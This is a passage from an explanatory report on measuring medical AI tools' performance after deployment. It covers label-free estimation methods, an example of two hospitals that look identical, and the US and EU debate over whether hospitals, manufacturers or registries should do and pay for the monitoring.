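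But comparing those two percentages gives a needless second look the same weight as a missed bleed. At five minutes per scan, rereading the 36 scans in the table's last row would take three hours and find eight missed bleeds. A radiologist reading this detector's unflagged scans at random would need nearly four hours to find one missed bleed. Fang and colleagues' calculation assumes that radiologists correct every error EMM points out, which is optimistic for faint bleeds.

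EMM is much better at finding some errors than at counting them all, since it would flag only about 8 of the 40 missed bleeds. Fang and colleagues suggest that a hospital could also track agreement over time as a sign of drift, but they did not test this.

EMM also depends on labels. Its networks learned from 18,370 labelled scans in a public dataset, and the benefit of adding more scans levelled off only at around 10,000. A hospital would need such a collection for each condition it wanted to monitor. Fang and colleagues also don't know whether the detector's maker used the same public scans, which would make EMM and the detector more likely to share errors. According to the Stanford HAI brief, performance also differed by gender, age and race.

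### Accuracy inferred from the AI's own confidence

If an AI gives each patient a predicted risk, a hospital can use those risks to estimate how accurate the AI is. Adding up the risks gives the expected number of patients with the condition, so:

expected sensitivity = sum of predicted risks among flagged patients / sum of predicted risks among all patients

The head-CT tool's expected sensitivity and PPV can be calculated from its risk estimates without anyone reading the scans. Suppose the tool gives its 185 flagged scans an average risk of 48.6% and the other 1,815 an average of 0.55%. The risks add up to about 90 in the first group and 10 in the second, so the expected sensitivity is 90 / 100, or 90%. The expected PPV is the average risk among the flagged scans, about 49%.

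The calculation assumes that the risks are well calibrated for current patients, but neural networks are often overconfident. If the tool flagged the same scans but gave them an average risk of 80% and the others 0.1%, the expected sensitivity would be 99% and the expected PPV 80%.

A common correction uses old cases with labels. A program divides the AI's raw scores by a number *T*, called the *temperature*, before converting them into risks:

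risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−score / T))

A score of 4 becomes a risk of 98% if *T* is 1, but 88% if *T* is 2. The program sets *T* so that the AI's average confidence matches its actual accuracy on the old cases.

One temperature may not be enough when a condition is rare. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* that an AI trained mostly on one kind of case tends to be too confident when it predicts that kind and not confident enough when it predicts a rare one. A single temperature can make the average confidence right but leave it wrong for both kinds of prediction. Their tool, MOVAL, corrects the confidence for each kind separately.

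They tested this on skin images from seven outside collections and on two sets of everyday photographs, many of them deliberately distorted. Separate corrections reduced the average error in the estimated sensitivity from 20 to 15 percentage points, and in the estimated PPV from 31 to 27. Combining several measures of confidence made the estimates even more accurate. But an estimate typically 15 points off could not reliably show that a tool's sensitivity had fallen from 90% to 80%. On chest X-rays, *Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics* (2025) reports that estimates were reliable under real shifts in the data, but failed in important ways when the researchers simulated changes in the patients or in how common the disease was.

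Another approach reuses old labelled cases and gives more weight to those that resemble current patients. Suppose people over 75 used to account for 20% of head scans and 40% of bleeds. The tool caught 84% of their bleeds and 94% of everyone else's, so its overall sensitivity was 90%. If people over 75 now account for 40% of scans, each of their old cases counts twice and each of the others counts as three-quarters of a case. The estimated sensitivity falls to 88%.

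This works if the mix of patients changes but the same findings still carry the same risk, which is called *covariate shift*. Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, offer an estimator designed for it and argue that detecting drift alone doesn't adequately measure the effect on performance. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that performance estimators commonly assume this kind of shift.

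### SUDO

Kiyasseh, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *A framework for evaluating clinical artificial intelligence systems without ground-truth annotations*, wanted a method that would still work if the AI was overconfident. Their method, SUDO, tests whether new cases resemble old ones with known answers:

1. The AI scores the new cases, and a program sorts them into bands, for example ten bands from the lowest to the highest predicted risk.
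2. The program temporarily labels cases from one band "healthy", adds an equal number of old cases that really were diseased, and trains a small classifier to tell the two groups apart.
3. It tests the classifier on other old cases with known answers.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3, this time labelling the new cases "diseased" and adding old healthy ones.
5. The difference between the two classifiers' performance is the band's SUDO value.

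If nearly everyone in the band is healthy, the first classifier will do well and the second badly, so the difference will be large. A difference near zero means the band is a mixture, and a person should check the AI's answers there.

Kiyasseh and colleagues tried SUDO on 656 skin images, on which two AIs performed far worse than on their original data, and on 85,054 images of lymph-node tissue from a hospital new to the AI. Across the bands, SUDO values tracked the true share of diseased cases, with absolute correlations between 0.76 and 0.84. SUDO also ranked the two skin AIs correctly. It gave values of 0.60 for patients with the lightest skin and 0.58 for those with the darkest, which matched the direction of a real gap in accuracy. This small difference could easily be chance, though, and they acknowledge that significance tests are still needed.

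SUDO doesn't give a sensitivity that a hospital could compare with last year's, and it can't be used to assess an individual patient. It also depends on the old labels being accurate. In simulated data, reversing a random half of the labels used in step 3 cut the correlation from 0.99 to 0.33. SUDO also became less useful when the researchers drastically changed how healthy and diseased cases differed.

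### Two hospitals that look identical

Every label-free method has trouble when the same findings come to mean something different. Imagine two hospitals that run the ward tool from the earlier example silently, so that nobody acts on its alerts. Each has 1,000 patients, with the same ages, vital signs and blood results, and no data are missing or late, so the tool gives the same risks at both. But at the second hospital, an infection with harmless-looking early signs is spreading, and patients with low scores deteriorate three times as often as at the first.

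| | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients | 200 | 200 |
| Sum of predicted risks, flagged | 80 | 80 |
| Sum of predicted risks, not flagged | 20 | 20 |
| Expected sensitivity | 80% | 80% |
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 80 | 80 |
| Unflagged patients who deteriorate | 20 | 60 |
| True sensitivity | 80% | 57% |

The inputs and outputs are the same at both hospitals, and a second AI reading the same records would agree with the tool equally often at each. Any method that uses only this information must give both hospitals the same estimate. An estimate of 80% is 23 points too high for the second hospital, and a compromise of 69% is off by 11 or 12 points for each. Collecting data on more patients or using a better algorithm wouldn't help, because nothing in the data distinguishes the two hospitals.

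The two settings could also be a single hospital before and after the infection arrived. Labels from the earlier period would then make the estimate look well founded, even though those labels describe a situation that no longer exists. The assumption that the same findings carry the same risk is easier to defend when a hospital starts seeing older patients than when a new disease or treatment appears.

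The hospitals could detect the difference by checking relatively few outcomes. If each checked a random 200 of its 800 unflagged patients, the first would find about 5 who deteriorated and the second about 15.

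## Who should do the monitoring, and who should pay?

Checking the outcomes of 200 patients is a modest job, but somebody has to do it and pay for it. In September 2025 the FDA asked the public how people measure the performance of AI devices in real use, including which metrics they used, what prompted a closer look, how they balanced expert review against automated checks, and what barriers and incentives they had met. It did not ask who should do the work, but many of the replies addressed that question. According to the trade news site MedTech Dive, the agency received more than 100 comments, with hospitals, manufacturers and patients taking different sides.

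### What each side asked for

The American Hospital Association, which represents nearly 5,000 hospitals and other healthcare organisations, wants vendors to be responsible for how their tools perform after sale. Its *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025) asks the agency to write standards for vendors that include performance metrics, thresholds that trigger further evaluation, and a duty to tell users how the tool is performing, with closer monitoring for riskier devices. The letter argues that vendors should have this duty because many AI systems are "black boxes" whose flaws a hospital can't easily find, monitoring burdens the people who use the tools, and some rural and other small hospitals have no staff for it. Many of those hospitals haven't deployed AI at all. The American College of Surgeons also supports monitoring and wants vendors, not surgeons or other clinicians,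 to do it.

Manufacturers oppose new universal monitoring requirements. AdvaMed, their largest US trade group, told the FDA that existing quality rules already provide "robust mechanisms" for surveillance after sale, and that duplicating them could harm safety and innovation. AdvaMed's *AI Policy Roadmap* (2025) had already argued that AI devices face the same FDA oversight as all other devices, before and after sale. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association would require special monitoring only in special circumstances. It suggested that a *locked* model, which doesn't change by itself, may not need special monitoring.

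Patients asked for open reporting and for different measures. Andrea Downing of the Light Collective, a patients' rights group, wrote that when a device goes wrong, patients experience it as extra visits and tests, confusion about a changed care plan, or distress, and she wants evaluations to count these. Dan Noyes, a healthcare AI strategist with a chronic illness, asked that patients be told when AI plays a part in their care and when its makers update it.

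### Who has the information?

No party has everything that monitoring requires:

| What monitoring needs | Who has it |
|---|---|
| Radiologists' reports and patients' later outcomes | Hospital |
| News of a scanner upgrade or a new laboratory code | Hospital |
| The AI's raw scores, training data and version history | Manufacturer |
| Results from other hospitals | Manufacturer or a registry, if hospitals share them |
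| Knowledge of confusion and distress | Patients |

The head-CT tool's manufacturer may know that the tool flagged 185 of last month's 2,000 scans, but it can't know that 90 of those showed a bleed unless the hospital shares the radiologists' reports. Even if the law required the manufacturer to do the monitoring, the hospital would still have work to do, such as extracting the reports and protecting patients' privacy. The manufacturer could spare the hospital's radiologists by hiring outside ones for blinded readings. But only the hospital can decide to withhold alerts for some patients, and its staff are the most likely to find out that the laboratory has changed a code.

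The hospitals' "black box" argument is a good reason to make manufacturers investigate and repair faults, share scores and announce updates, but a weaker reason to make them measure sensitivity. Measuring sensitivity requires only the AI's answers and the correct answers, so nobody has to look inside the model. The opacity becomes a problem when sensitivity falls and somebody has to find out why. The manufacturer can then check whether the software version changed, examine the raw scores and compare the hospital's images with the training data.

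With generative AI, the manufacturer may not be able to inspect the model either. Many of these products run on a *foundation model*, a large general-purpose model that another company built and may update. An update could change a device's answers even though the device's manufacturer changed nothing.

The argument about locked models is the weakest in the comments. The four systems that Kopanitsa followed and the Scottish mammography AI all began to perform differently although nobody had changed them. A model that keeps learning has one more way to go wrong, but a locked model can't adapt when its surroundings change. The hospitals' letter has a related weakness, since it describes AI tools as continually updating themselves, which these systems did not do.

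### Who gains from a good result?

A manufacturer that measures its own product has an interest in a good result, and it can influence the figure without falsifying anything. For example, the sensitivity of Google's mammography system was 91% or 54%, depending on how long Kelly and colleagues followed the women. A company free to choose its method could truthfully publish the higher figure. If manufacturers do the measuring, somebody else should set the reference standard, the follow-up period and the treatment of unchecked cases beforehand.

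Manufacturers have also done little voluntary research on patient outcomes. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) searched for trials of every AI device the FDA had cleared by December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 devices were linked to a registered prospective trial, and three had a study of outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. Lunde attributes this partly to poor financial incentives. The search would have missed unpublished company studies, and a trial is not the same as monitoring. Still, a company that can sell a device without outcome evidence has little commercial reason to pay for it.

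Hospitals aren't neutral either, because they have chosen the tool, paid for it and rearranged their work around it. They also have a reason not to measure its sensitivity, because if they find that it has fallen, they may have to withdraw the tool, and a lawyer could later ask what they knew and when.

The association also asks the FDA to exempt administrative tools and *clinical decision support*, software that makes recommendations a clinician can review independently. Some of this software is not a medical device under US law. The exemption would save hospitals work on tools they build themselves, but they would also benefit less from a monitoring duty on vendors. A note-writing tool usually falls outside device law, so the hospital would still have to find the details that the tool invented or left out.

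Patients have the least to gain from results that make the AI look good, but they can't see the data. Some of the measures they propose are practical. A hospital could count extra appointments from its booking system, although it would need a comparison group to tell whether the AI had caused them. To measure confusion or distress, it would have to ask patients, and, as with clinicians' feedback buttons, those who responded might not be typical.

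Open reporting could make it harder to hide bad results, but only if everyone measured the same way. Otherwise, it would penalise the hospitals that check most thoroughly, because a hospital that re-reads a sample of unflagged scans will report more missed bleeds than one that never checks them.

### Who would bear the cost?

If manufacturers had to pay for monitoring, hospitals would probably bear part of the cost through higher prices. The hospital association says vendors have often passed on another cost, the fees for FDA applications. It still matters who does the work, because some of it needs doing only once. Mayo's team took six months to build a monitoring platform for one model. A manufacturer could build one such platform and spread the cost over all its customers, so that 50 hospitals wouldn't each have to build their own.

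This arrangement favours large manufacturers, because a company with three customers would have to build much the same platform as one with 300. *Beyond the Algorithm*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, argues more generally that regulating AI throughout its life raises barriers to entry and concentrates the market.

The hospital association suggests that federal agencies provide training, technical help and possibly grants for hospitals with few resources. Grants could pay for staff but wouldn't give a hospital more cases. A rural hospital that performs 200 head scans a month, 10 of which show a bleed, would take 14 months to collect the 139 bleeds needed for one estimate of sensitivity, even if somebody else read every scan for free.

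When a hospital builds its own model, it is both developer and user, so the dispute between the two disappears, but so does any outside check. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to create separate rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves. According to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, he proposes that the law neither treat these models as commercial devices nor leave them unregulated.

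### What US rules require now

No general US rule requires manufacturers to keep measuring the accuracy of their AI devices after sale. They must handle complaints and report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused. The FDA can also attach conditions to a particular device.

The main weakness in AdvaMed's case is that these rules depend on somebody noticing a problem. Suppose the head-CT tool's sensitivity fell from 90% to 70%. It would miss 20 more bleeds a month, but radiologists read every scan and would find most of them. With no injury and no obvious malfunction, there might be nothing to report, although patients with bleeds would wait longer for a reading. The hospital association points out that the FDA's reporting system has categories for malfunction, injury and death but none for a shift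 between the training data and current patients.

The quality rules have a similar gap. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) explains that they require a manufacturer to verify a device again after release if its design changes. But drift can make an AI worse without any design change. A *predetermined change control plan*, in which a manufacturer tells the FDA beforehand how it expects to modify its software, doesn't close the gap, because drift can also come from changes the manufacturer didn't plan, such as a hospital upgrading its scanner.

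AdvaMed is more convincing when it says that no single approach to monitoring suits every device. A rule requiring monthly sensitivity figures would be easy to meet for some radiology tools but impossible for a ten-year risk score.

More detailed advice has been slow to arrive. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) announced draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life. For fiscal 2026, the FDA put the final version on its second-tier list, which covers documents it will publish if resources permit. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that it is now among the top priorities for fiscal 2027, which ends in September 2027. Even final guidance is only a recommendation and doesn't bind manufacturers as a regulation would.

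### The FDA's questions about generative AI

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, and this time it did ask who should do the monitoring. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the agency wants advice on dividing the work among manufacturers, clinicians, hospitals, professional societies and others. The paper suggests three kinds of monitoring:

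- A manufacturer could repeat a fixed set of tests from time to time. This would reveal that an updated foundation model had changed the device's answers, but not that the hospital's patients had changed, because the test cases stay the same.
- Clinicians could review a sample of current outputs. This can catch both kinds of change, but it takes the most staff time.
- Somebody could watch for drift or declining performance. Without labels, this has all the weaknesses of label-free monitoring.

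The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty about a device before sale in exchange for stronger monitoring afterwards. This appeals because nobody can test every question a user might ask a generative AI. But less testing before sale makes the later monitoring harder. In the head-CT example, a hospital that has to measure the tool's starting sensitivity itself needs more than four times as many bleeds to notice a fall to 80%. The exchange would move work from the manufacturer's test laboratory to the hospitals, unless the manufacturer also had to pay for the extra labels. Lenz notes that the FDA has suggested such exchanges before but has been reluctant to make them.

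None of this is policy yet. The FDA says on its web page for *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance, and it leaves open whether it has the legal power to do what the paper discusses. Lenz thinks the FDA may need new powers to carry out the monitoring ideas. The law firm Covington warned in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that formal policy could be months or years away. In October the FDA listed draft guidance on generative AI among its priorities for fiscal 2027.

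The paper states more firmly that a device's manufacturer has to evaluate the finished product, even if another company supplied the foundation model. That company could give the FDA a confidential file about its model, but according to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), the manufacturer would still have to show independently that the device is safe and effective.

The discussion paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. One came from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation whose members include both device manufacturers and health systems. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the Chamber asks for monitoring in proportion to a device's risk, without abrupt jumps between categories, and for rules that are workable for healthcare providers. It also wants tests of specific tasks to show where a device is and isn't reliable,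 instead of a general verdict on its "competency". The hospital association and AdvaMed also favour a risk-based approach. All three can agree on this because it determines how much monitoring a device needs without specifying who has to do it.

### Duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act divides the work between the *provider*, who develops an AI system and puts it on the market, and the *deployer*, who uses it in the course of work. The main duties don't apply yet. For the head-CT tool, the provider is the manufacturer and the deployer is the hospital. The Act treats AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside body's assessment before sale. This covers most diagnostic software.

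Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a plan for monitoring it after sale, and to collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its life. Article 26 requires the deployer to:

- use the system as the provider's instructions say;
- assign its oversight to people with the training and authority to do it;
- monitor its operation on the basis of the instructions;
- keep the logs it controls for at least six months;
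- stop using it and inform the provider and the authorities if it may present a serious enough risk.

On paper, this is much of what the hospital association wants in the US. But the Act says only that deployers "may" supply the performance data that providers have to analyse. It doesn't require hospitals to produce labels, and a provider can't calculate sensitivity without them. A provider could also write regular checks into the instructions, which the hospital would then have to carry out. The contract would determine who pays for the radiologist.

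The Act originally applied these duties to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 August 2028. The agreement also moved the date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for some systems that are high-risk because of their use, including those that triage emergency patients. In December 2025 the European Commission also proposed exempting medical devices from most of the Act's direct requirements, to avoid overlap with device law. Device law already requires manufacturers to collect and review data on their devices in use, but it was not written to address drift.

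### Sharing the work among hospitals

Hospitals can each do less checking if they pool their results. If 20 hospitals each check 140 random head scans, at three minutes per scan, each spends seven hours and finds about seven bleeds. Together they have about 140 bleeds, enough to measure the tool's average sensitivity to within five points. With only its own seven bleeds, a hospital would have a margin of about 22 points. In its comments to the FDA, the American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA) also recommended sharing data across institutions, according to its *Washington Download* (2025).

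The FDA is now paying ECRI, a US nonprofit that works on patient safety, to monitor the real-world performance of AI devices, under a contract that ECRI (2026) announced on 3 December 2026. *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026) reports that ECRI will recruit hospitals until March 2027, analyse 12 months of their data and publish the results on public dashboards. If the 12 months begin only after recruitment ends, they will run until spring 2028. ECRI will also test selected devices in its own laboratory, according to a Taiwanese news report, *FDA 授權 AI 醫材突破 1,600 款 攜手 ECRI 建立醫院監控系統追蹤實測成效* (康, 2026). If a device does well in the laboratory and badly in one hospital, the cause is probably something at that hospital.

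ECRI collects reports of incidents in which AI may have contributed to an error, investigates them, and shares its findings with whoever sent the report. Like clinicians' written comments, these reports can warn of a fault but can't show how common it is.

The American College of Radiology (ACR) runs a registry for imaging AI called Assess-AI. Radiology departments send it their AI's results, along with details of the scans and information from the radiologists' reports. A department can then compare its figures with other departments'. The registry costs little per case because it relies on work that radiologists do anyway, but it uses their signed reports as labels, so any faults in the reports carry over to the labels.

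A pooled average can also hide a hospital where the AI fails. In the Swiss mammography study by Blum and colleagues, the AI failed to flag 15% of the cancers across two devices, but 36% on one of them. A clinic using that device would see only the 15% on the dashboard.

Publishing each hospital's figure separately doesn't fully solve this, because each has few cases. Suppose the head-CT tool still finds 90% of bleeds at 19 of the 20 hospitals, but only 50% at the other. The average falls to 88%, a drop well within the margin of error. The registry could instead raise an alarm whenever a hospital's tool misses four or more of its seven bleeds. Each round of checks would then have about a 5% chance of raising a false alarm somewhere among the other 19 hospitals, but only a 50% chance of catching the bad one. Statisticians can make a small hospital's figure less erratic by pulling it towards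 the average, but this works worst for a hospital that really is different.

A voluntary pool is likely to attract hospitals that already have staff and data systems for monitoring, and their results may be a poor guide to how an AI performs at a rural hospital with an older scanner. The ACR stressed in its comments to the FDA that hospitals should test an AI locally before they accept it.

A pool is good at showing whether hospitals share a problem. If misses rise at all 20 hospitals after a software update, the manufacturer has to investigate. If they rise at only one, that hospital should first check its own scanners and patients. Someone at the hospital also needs the authority to switch the tool off. Marcus Schabacker, ECRI's chief executive, told buyers in November 2026 to settle this before they introduce a device, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with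 the FDA to track how AI* (2026). He also warned against relying on a clinician's brief glance at each image, because a hospital that doesn't audit those glances can't know how many errors they catch.
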